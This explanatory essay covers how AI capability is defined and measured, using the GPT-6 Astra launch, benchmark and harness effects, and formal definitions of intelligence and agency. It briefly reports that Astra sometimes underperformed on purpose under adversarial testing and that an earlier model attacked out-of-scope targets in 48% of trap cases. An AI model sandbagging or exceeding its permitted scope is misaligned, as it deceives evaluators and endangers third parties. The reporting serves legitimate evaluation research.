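# How AI capability should be defined and measured: reasoning tasks and sustained agency

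## Why do tests disagree about how capable an AI system is?

An AI system's capability is what it can do under stated conditions. Developers measure it to compare their models, safety researchers to judge what a model might make possible, and forecasters to estimate how fast the field is moving. Nobody can observe capability directly, so they all rely on tests, most of which belong to one of two broad families. Reasoning tests consist of bounded problems with checkable answers, such as proofs, puzzles and exam questions. Tests of sustained agency put a system in charge of something and track whether it keeps making sensible decisions as the consequences of its earlier ones accumulate. It is an open question how well a good result in one family predicts performance in the other, and in September 2026 this question became part of a public quarrel.

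On September 3 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate browsers, spreadsheets and desktop software. At the press briefing OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day look back on Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine as intelligent as a human in every area. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." His claim was more tentative than the headlines, since he offered it as a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Before the launch he had said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI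 President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that things had not gone that way at all.

The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, contains no claim to AGI. On it the company calls Astra the world's most intelligent model and says that it "saturates" three well-known tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) pointed to an odd omission: OpenAI left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, although its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, posted that AGI had arrived. He gave no definition. (He had already announced its arrival in March, as Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang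 says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reported.)

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that had confirmed the most striking of Astra's scores, was more careful. It runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out alone. ARC Prize praised the result in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but added "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test for AGI. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked what "smarter than humans" could mean before someone says which humans, at what, and with which tools.

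According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, thought that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of those criteria describe something closer to superintelligence and that critics keep raising the standard. The objection is partly right, since the criteria are demanding and are only a proposal from two people. But they are written down, so anyone can check a system against them, which isn't possible with Huang's post.

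Choosing among the formal definitions of general intelligence would settle part of the disagreement, but it would not show what Astra can do. For that, the label is less useful than a distinction made in Business Standard between producing one answer to one prompt and pursuing a goal across many decisions, corrections and uses of tools. Any system should therefore be assessed separately on how well it solves a bounded problem and how well it keeps acting toward a goal.

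Tests can disagree about how much a new model improves on its predecessor without anyone having made a mistake. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same table, Astra scores 61.2 and Sol 60.9 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that Artificial Analysis, the independent firm behind the index, found Astra worse than Sol at customer support and at reasoning across long documents.

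### Capability, performance and propensity

Capability is what a system can do, which people have to infer from its performance on particular occasions. Success is stronger evidence than failure. If a model solves a problem whose answer it has never seen, it has shown that it can solve it. If it fails, it may have lacked the ability, or it may have had poor tools, too little time or unclear instructions. It may also have failed deliberately. Business Standard reports that under adversarial testing Astra was sometimes able to underperform on purpose. This ambiguity is one reason developers report their best runs. OpenAI's launch page notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is the setting for how much computation a model spends on reasoning. The maximum is a reasonable estimate of the most a system can do, but a poor estimate of what a customer will ordinarily get.

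Scores also vary more than reporting them to one decimal place suggests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the score listed for Claude Fable 5.1 (a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic) changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% within about a day. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that a score depends on the saved version of the model, the time and computing power it may use, the software around it, and the grading method, which can itself vary from run to run. OpenAI gave a similar explanation. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy at Stanford were more critical and spoke of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to raise the score. They also complained that OpenAI's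 technical documentation for its hallucination test omits the number of test items.

One of the revisions shows why a capability claim should state the test conditions. OpenAI changed Sol's score on an in-house test of hacking skill from 5.5% to 11.5%, then told Forlini that it might restore the lower score because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. Both figures are true of Sol, but 5.5% is the relevant one for customers, while 11.5% is relevant to anyone worried about what OpenAI's own staff could do with Sol.

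Propensity is a different matter again: it is what a system tends to do when more than one course is open to it. OpenAI's launch page happens to contain a neat pair of results. ExploitGym is a test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra succeeded in 42.4% of cases against Sol's 30.3%. OpenAI also built a version with a trap, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would attack something outside its permitted scope. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra was the better attacker and, in this test, the less wayward one. A reader who took the trap result for a measure of skill would get the ranking backwards. (A reader who took it for a guarantee would also be unwise, since OpenAI staged the situation itself and a tendency may not carry over to other situations.)

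On long tasks, it is harder to tell whether an agent lacks a skill or isn't using it. An agent that abandons a project after three hours may have been unable to continue, or it may have been able to and stopped anyway. The project's owner is left with unfinished work in both cases, but the remedies differ.

### What a benchmark score covers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which allows people to compare systems. It stops being useful when it is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Five of those models range from 17.4% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of multistep business workflows, so someone who saw only the science scores would miss large differences between them.

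Saturation depends on the test as well as the systems, so it does not show that the systems have mastered the skill. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of building attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that models might have seen some of those flaws before, so it assembled a new set from the preceding three months. On the new set, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original. The drops could be due to prior exposure to the original flaws, a harder set of new ones, or a stricter standard of success, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

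The concern behind the fresh set is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. If a model recalls a flaw from its training data, its score reflects memory as well as skill. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued more broadly in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, well before Astra, that a machine may be unable to do what a person with the same exam score can do. Bar exams are a tolerable filter for human lawyers partly because people who pass them tend to have other abilities that the exams don't test, such as keeping an appointment or noticing that a client is confused. Nobody can assume that a machine that passes also has those abilities. Walsh raised a similar objection to the Astra headlines, saying that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation,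 which are far from all of human intelligence.

An AI agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. An agent is an AI model that chooses actions with tools, sees their results and continues toward a goal. ARC Prize tested the same model, Astra, in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows long. Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. TechRepublic, drawing on VentureBeat, reports an even larger gain by Nvidia, which raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 from roughly 30% to 100% by adding elaborate memory and tools.

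ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as ways to answer different questions, and this seems right. To find out which company has the better model, testers should run every model in the same plain harness. An agent's behavior in actual use is better tested in the harness it will have, because nobody deploys a model without one. It is a mistake to use the 99.9% figure, which several commentators called inflated, to compare models.

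ARC Prize's account of the games also helps to distinguish reasoning, planning and execution, which people often conflate. Reasoning is working out what follows from the available information. Planning is choosing a sequence of actions in advance. Execution is carrying out the sequence, noticing when something goes wrong, and adjusting. In one game, Astra noted where the objects were and how they interacted, which is reasoning. It then planned by writing an ordered list of moves in a private shorthand (extend one mechanism, retract another, shorten the first). In a different harness, where it could run code, it wrote a small program to check its predictions against what the game did, which is part of execution. A test that grades only the final answer can't show which of the three failed.

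### Three lengths of time

A claim that an agent "worked for three months" can mean very different things, depending on the kind of time. Human working time is how long the task would take a skilled person. Running time is how long the agent takes in real time. Simulated time is how much time passes in the world the test simulates.

Suppose a test has an agent order stock for a simulated bakery. A skilled buyer would need six hours of work to make all the decisions. The agent finishes in 40 minutes, during which the bakery's calendar advances by 90 days. A press office could describe the same run using whichever of these three figures sounds best.

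Of the three, human working time comes closest to measuring how much work a task contains. Running time mostly reflects speed, and a longer run can be a bad sign. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI puts Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol at roughly 75, with Astra scoring higher. Simulated time is the easiest to inflate because the test's designer controls the calendar. A simulated year with one decision a month contains only twelve decisions, and would be far easier to get through than a simulated week with two hundred decisions that each limit the next.

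No measure of duration directly counts those dependent decisions. One of ARC Prize's measures counts actions instead of time, on the reasoning that the number of actions shows how much experience a player needed before it understood the game. ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes of human working time per game. Simulated time hardly applies, since nothing happens in the games until the player moves.

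### Where the two families overlap

Sustained agency is the ability to pursue goals effectively through a long chain of dependent decisions, correcting errors on the way. Tests of it overlap with reasoning tests, because an agent that spends a day repairing a large piece of software has to reason through dozens of bounded problems. Reasoning tests can also require agency. Most people would call ARC-AGI-3 a reasoning test, yet the player must explore, set its own goals and change course as new information comes in. ARC Prize calls what it measures "agentic intelligence".

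Puzzles and long work differ in degree, mainly in how long a mistake can go on doing damage. A bad move in a puzzle adds a few moves and the next puzzle starts afresh, while an early misjudgement in long work stays in the files, the budget or the stock room until somebody finds it. Long work also strains memory in a way that an exam does not. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so OpenAI's coding agent Codex has summarised earlier work whenever the window filled. OpenAI acknowledges on the launch page that each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed, and an agent that has lost that detail may well try the same repair again. Astra can therefore take notes as it works in Codex and search its earlier context windows.

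Brockman told Stratechery that simply writing things down had taken models "unreasonably far". Memory matters for short tasks as well as for work that lasts for weeks. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differed by 37 points, mostly because of what the harness allowed it to retain, in games that take a person about ten minutes.

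## How have intelligence and general capability been defined?

The notes and history that a harness preserves for Astra could count as part of the system's intelligence or as a crutch, depending on the definition. Researchers have offered many definitions and agreed on none. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, suggests a way to compare them, borrowed from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. When a scientist replaces a loose everyday word with an exact one, the replacement can't be correct or incorrect. It can only be more or less satisfactory, judged by its closeness to ordinary usage, its exactness, its simplicity and its usefulness for further research. (Chen's own candidate defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions.)

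On this view, a definition may suit one purpose but not another. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can run an operation for months needs to check how each definition accounts for time and whether it requires the system to act or to learn.

### Reward over a whole lifetime

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed the definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had proposed and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically, with an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Because the environment determines what earns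 reward, the same framework can describe a chess game, a puzzle or a job.

The measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, described by the probability that it takes each action given everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
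- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from the first turn onward without end;
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of description. An environment that needs 20 more bits than another therefore counts for about a millionth as much.

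Time affects the measure through $V$. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. The ranking depends on how many turns are counted, and Legg and Hutter did not want to set a limit, since for any limit some task needs more turns. Instead, they required the total reward in every environment to be at most 1, which makes the infinite sum finite, and let the rewards in each environment determine how much late rewards are worth compared with early ones.

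The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence scores an agent's conduct over a whole interaction, including its willingness to give up a reward now for a larger one later. It predates by nearly twenty years the question of whether a chatbot could run a shop. One toy environment that illustrates this scoring is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn. Climbing earns nothing, but climbing and then sliding down on the next turn earns over five times as much as resting for both turns. An agent that looks only one turn ahead never climbs, except by accident. The definition also scores learning, because the agent isn't told which environment it is in and any reward it misses while finding out lowers its total.

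But the measure counts turns rather than time, so an agent can take as long as it likes over each action without lowering its score. Legg and Hutter reject limits on computation as part of the definition. They point out that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. They also accept that a machine that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would score well. This is reasonable for a theory of intelligence, but it makes the measure less suited to judging an agent that has to meet deadlines.

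The weights cause a further problem. A business with suppliers, staff and fickle customers takes a very long program to describe, so its share of the sum is minute. Legg and Hutter make the same point about chess to explain why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have very low universal intelligence. Their justification for the weights is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. I's a fair complaint about any practical use of the measure: simplicity may be a good guide to which hypothesis to try first, but it is a poor guide to which environments an employer will put an agent in. (The measure also judges agents by their expected success, so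 it allows for a sensible agent that comes to a bad end, as in Legg and Hutter's game where the obvious thirteenth answer gets the player shot.)

Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a task they called "not straightforward". The natural approach is to sample many simulated environments, substitute a computable measure of complexity, and add up the weighted results. Any such test is finite, so the tester has to choose how many environments to sample and how many turns to run in each. The number of turns sets a horizon, which Legg and Hutter had avoided choosing.

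### Skill for the experience spent

A system could earn a high total reward because its developers had prepared it for exactly the environments in the test. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, made this his main objection to measuring AI by skill. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" any level of skill at a given task. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with a general ability to learn, so their skill is evidence of intelligence. A chess program may have no such ability, and its skill would then reflect its programmers' intelligence.

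Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula, slightly abbreviated, is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

The average runs over a chosen set of tasks $T$. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and $\omega_T$ is the value that the tester places on solving it. $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system up to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of that course. The fraction does most of the work:

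- $GD$, generalization difficulty, is how much of the solution a system would still have to work out, given its starting state and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly;
- $P$, priors, is how much of the solution the system had at the start;
- $E$, experience, is how much relevant and new information it received during training.

Chollet expresses generalization difficulty, priors and experience relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two systems both reach the required skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. Each system's score is that difficulty divided by the sum of its priors and experience. The first had priors of 0.1 and used 0.2 of experience, so it scores 0.6/0.3, or 2. The second had priors of 0.2 and used 0.4 of experience, so it scores 0.6/0.6, or 1. By this measure the first is twice as intelligent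 on this task, although both are equally skilled.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees two examples, −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero", but this fails on a new point, −0.1, whose label is true. A learner that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right, though it would have stored more information than it needed to fit those examples. In his view, an intelligent system has to prepare for situations that differ from its training, and the shortest rule that fits the training data may leave out information it will need.

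This definition is thus about learning, but it also covers action, since a task can be a game in which each response changes what comes next. Chollet separates a training phase from an evaluation phase, and only the evaluation counts toward skill. Legg and Hutter's sum, by contrast, includes the reward an agent loses while learning. If an agent bankrupts a bakery three times before it learns to order flour, those losses lower its score, whereas in Chollet's formula they matter only through the information they supplied. He says the formula could be extended to account for time, energy and risk, and notes that risk matters a great deal to living things. For simplicity, he also assumes that the system starts each new task with nothing learned from earlier ones, although he says the scheme extends to a system that keeps learning throughout its life.

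Chollet's formula uses the same incomputable notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter's, and he concedes that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. For a large language model, it is hard even to say where training begins. The enormous amount of text it has read counts as experience if we start from the untrained network, but as prior knowledge if we start from the released product. Chollet proposed comparing only systems with similar priors, on puzzles new to both the systems and their developers, and the first ARC puzzles were his attempt to do this. He doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes about the right view of his definition. One speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

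### Ten abilities of an educated adult

Neither formula can score an actual product. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set out to do so, using the human mind as the standard. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of human test scores, and adapted the tests for machines. The co-authors include Gary Marcus, who later doubted the claims made for Astra.

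The definition has ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
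| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning, adapting to feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and updating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perceiving, reasoning about and generating images | 0 | 4 |
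| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Between the two models the total more than doubled, while long-term memory storage stayed at zero. The tests of storage include recalling a story or a sequence after a delay, and applying a user's corrections consistently later on without a reminder. A system that fails them can do excellent work within one session and then repeat on Tuesday the mistake that somebody corrected on Monday. (Both models are older than Astra, so the scores can't settle whether it still has the gap.)

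*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, points out an advantage of this approach. The list of abilities comes from an existing theory, so nobody can quietly drop the ones on which a favoured system does badly. The audit also finds that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't state whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. Leaving out agency matters for long work. The table includes planning as one part of reasoning but gives execution no points of its own. The memory tests include a delay and the speed tests are timed, but no test measures performance over weeks.

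*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses five dimensions to survey how researchers evaluate agents. Two of them are missing from the measure by Hendrycks and colleagues: autonomy, the capacity to operate without outside guidance, and temporal coherence, which means staying consistent across memory, context and intent. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that they set out to measure the abilities of a mind, and that they say their score does not directly predict automation. That answer is sound as long as nobody reads GPT-5's score of 57% as the share of a person's job it could do.

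### When one ability is missing

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to the equal weights, calling the ten-domain score a flat checklist because a system that scores 90% on processing speed earns 9 points toward general intelligence even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) objects to the averaging because an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, whereas human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning, for example, needs working memory.

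His alternative is the generalized mean. For scores $s_1$ to $s_n$ it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the exponent $p$ controls how much one strength can compensate for a weakness. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which one gets by multiplying the $n$ scores and taking the $n$th root. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and as $p$ falls toward minus infinity only the lowest score counts.

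A system that scores 60% in nine abilities and 0% in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 54%, which makes it look only slightly weaker than a system that scores 60% in all ten. Its geometric mean is 0, because the scores are multiplied together and one of them is zero. The power mean with exponent $p = 0.5$ falls between the two, at about 49%.

Fourati averages the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing a single exponent. The example then scores about 21%. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58% (his figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one in the table above). He says these lower scores are closer to the models' results on hard reasoning tests. But he compares only two models, and the share of puzzles solved is not in the same units as a combined score for ten abilities, so the similarity could easily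 be a coincidence.

The measure is also very sensitive near zero. If the example system improves its missing ability from 0% to 30%, its arithmetic mean rises from 54% to 57%, while its geometric mean rises from 0 to 56%. Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% despite its zero for storage, because his calculation replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. In the example, replacing the zero with one millionth of full marks would give a geometric mean of about 16%, and one billionth would give about 8%, although no memory test could measure the difference between those two scores. The combined score has the same problem to a lesser degree because it is partly based on the geometric mean.

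Fourati's criticism still holds despite these difficulties. An average hides the fact that matters most for long work, and listing the ten scores side by side reveals it without any need to choose an exponent. It is still disputed whether a missing ability can be supplied from outside. Reynolds thinks that models with huge context windows or external search only fake persistence. A warehouse manager may not care whether an agent remembers last week's delivery or looks it up, as long as it does look it up. Reynolds would count Astra's note-taking in Codex as cheating, while the manager would count it as a fix. The way to decide is to check whether such an agent stops repeating mistakes after they have been corrected.

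### Rank among people, and paid work

AI companies have mostly preferred definitions that compare a system's output with people's, and *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) collects several. Microsoft describes AGI as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks. Google describes it as an AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, quoted earlier, describes it as highly autonomous systems and compares them with humans on economically valuable work. Fletcher and Khan note that none of these definitions specifies which humans, so the comparison could be with the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random.

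Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had addressed that gap in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They treat AGI as a series of stages instead of a single threshold, and rate systems on performance and generality. The performance scale starts at "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" and "virtuoso" correspond to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and "superhuman" means better than everyone. Because performance and generality are rated separately, a narrow chess program can be superhuman while a general chatbot is only emerging. A further scale rates autonomy, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to an agent that works by itself.

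Keeping autonomy separate is sensible because it is partly the owner's decision. A hospital, for example, may use a very capable system only as a consultant. But the separation makes it easy to rate a system's performance on short tasks and then let it work autonomously, as though the rating also covered autonomy. A system could beat 90% of professionals at hour-long tasks and fall below the median at month-long projects. Fletcher and Khan raise this problem in general form, objecting that the levels don't specify which tasks count or how a tester should sample them. Testers may include month-long tasks, but the scheme doesn't require them to.

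Of the three company definitions above, only the Charter's requires autonomy. Read literally, it also requires sustained agency, since much paid work consists of long chains of dependent decisions. But it specifies no test, no list of jobs and no period over which the system must outperform people. Any list of valuable work would also change over time, because the price of work tends to fall when machines can do it cheaply. According to Fletcher and Khan, leaked documents from OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. A profit threshold is easier to audit, but it measures sales and costs as much as capability, and Fletcher and Khan note that putting one in a contract can reward a company for delay or vagueness.

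Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a better attempt in the same spirit with his "Economic Turing Test". As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an agent passes if it does a job on trial and the employer then hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it passes for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The test lasts only as long as the employer's trial, so it would reveal a good deal about whether an agent can keep going if the trial ran for three months, but very little if it ran for an afternoon.

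### Is generality the wrong target?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include Yann LeCun, reject generality altogether in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that humans, the cognitive scientists' favourite example of general intelligence, are specialists. In their view, evolution fitted people to a narrow range of tasks, and people overlook the rest because they can't do them. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only in comparison with other humans, since an ordinary computer can beat him. They test the popular definitions for whether they are feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and find that none passes. In place of AGI, they propose an intelligence that can learn to outperform humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks.

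Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of any of these. Both sides can be right, since Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could do with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it can do within the limits that an assessor always has to deal with.

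The definitions in this section hold up fairly well against the criticisms from Goldfeder and colleagues. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single method works best on every problem. But the theorem concerns performance averaged evenly over all possible problems, and Legg and Hutter deliberately weight them unevenly. Their measure also ranks agents without requiring any agent to be good at everything. The complaint against Chollet and against Hendrycks and colleagues is that they say "general" when they mean "general by human standards". Both acknowledge this, so the fault is in the label, and the tests would work just as well under another name. *Levels of AGI* can be defended on the grounds that it grades breadth and never requires a system to master every task. The Charter's definition is the hardest to defend.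 Goldfeder and colleagues object that an assessor would face an ever-growing set of tasks, and the only answer is to test a sample of jobs and state which ones.

A definition based on speed of adaptation also has gaps. It is close to Chollet's proposal and needs the same safeguards, because a model that encountered a task in training will seem to adapt to it immediately. Someone also has to decide which tasks are "important", which is no easier than deciding which work is economically valuable.

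A more serious gap for long work is that a test of adaptation can miss whether an agent retains what it learns. Suppose one agent learns to order stock for the simulated bakery in two days and another takes five, but the faster agent loses part of what it has learned each time its context window fills. By the sixth week, it orders worse than the slower one. A test that ended on day five would still rank the faster agent higher. GPT-5's scores of 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning and none for long-term storage suggest that learning and retention are separate abilities.

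## What would it mean to define capability by staying viable?

An agent running a bakery will eventually put it out of business if it keeps forgetting how to order flour and nobody steps in. This suggests a blunter way to define capability, by whether the agent, or whatever it runs, keeps going rather than by a list of separate abilities. This definition is appealing because people rarely dispute this kind of failure. Examiners who disagree about whether an essay shows good planning will still agree about whether a shop has closed.

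However, "still going" can mean three things. An agent may *keep to a goal*, still working toward what its owner asked for after hundreds of decisions. It may *keep an operation solvent*, so that the business it runs keeps paying its costs. Or it may *maintain itself* by securing the resources it runs on, such as computing power, electricity and repairs. *If a tree casts a shadow is it telling the time?*, a paper on agents and computation, describes self-maintenance in physical terms: a real-world agent must extract energy from its environment to persist.

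An agent can keep to its goal, keep a business solvent, or secure its own means of running without doing the other two. It could keep to a bad plan until the money ran out. An agent running a bakery with no competitors could keep it solvent for a year even if it forgot that the owner wanted to sell only rye bread. A computer worm secures its own means of running by copying itself from machine to machine, but it couldn't manage a bakery. And since a company normally pays for a commercial agent's computing, the agent can keep to its goal and keep a shop solvent without maintaining itself.

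Sustained agency is closest to keeping to a goal. Viability means staying within the limits that an agent or its operation must keep to in order to continue. It includes solvency and self-maintenance.

### What descriptions of agents leave out

Definitions of AI agents mostly concern goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. Shavit and colleagues' definition is the most explicit about duration, requiring actions that "consistently contribute towards achieving goals over an extended period of time". None of the seven requires an agent to cover its costs or maintain the machines it runs on, and neither do the five dimensions that Lassiter and Bent use.

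From the seven definitions Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is how far the agent can act without outside direction or control.
- Efficacy combines how much the agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Complete control of a simulation earns a 3, and complete control of a physical environment earns a 5.
- Goal complexity runs from a single goal pursued directly, through many subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order, to goals that the agent generates for itself.
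- Generality runs from one task to the whole range of human cognitive tasks.

They then graded four systems, all of them old by now:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

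The car has the highest grades for autonomy and efficacy, although people charge it, clean it and insure it. Goal complexity comes closest to measuring whether an agent can stay viable, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating it from the length of the plans an agent can carry out. They compare this with the effort the same task takes a person. But an agent can complete a very long plan while someone else pays all its costs.

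The omission is reasonable because their purpose was to help regulators decide how much oversight an agent needs. What an agent can do to the world matters more for that decision than whether it can pay for its own electricity. They also point out that a profile changes when the same model gets new tools or a new setting. An agent's ability to stay viable would probably change even more.

### Variables that must stay within limits

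In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby looked for a definition of survival that an observer could apply without deciding what an animal was thinking. Matter and energy are indestructible, so an observer can't identify the moment of death from physics alone. Yet a live horse obviously differs from a dead one, and Ashby noted that the two sell for different prices.

His answer was that each species has *essential variables* that must stay within certain limits for the animal to survive. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 soon kills him. The essential variables are closely linked, so when a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops and its body temperature falls.

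To find the essential variables, an observer pushes one variable at a time away from its usual value. If the disturbance fades, the variable matters little. If the deviation grows until the animal has turned into something very different, the variable is essential. The same test would work on a bakery. If the owner halves the advertising budget, sales may dip and recover, but if the food licence lapses, the shop closes, the staff leave and the flour spoils.

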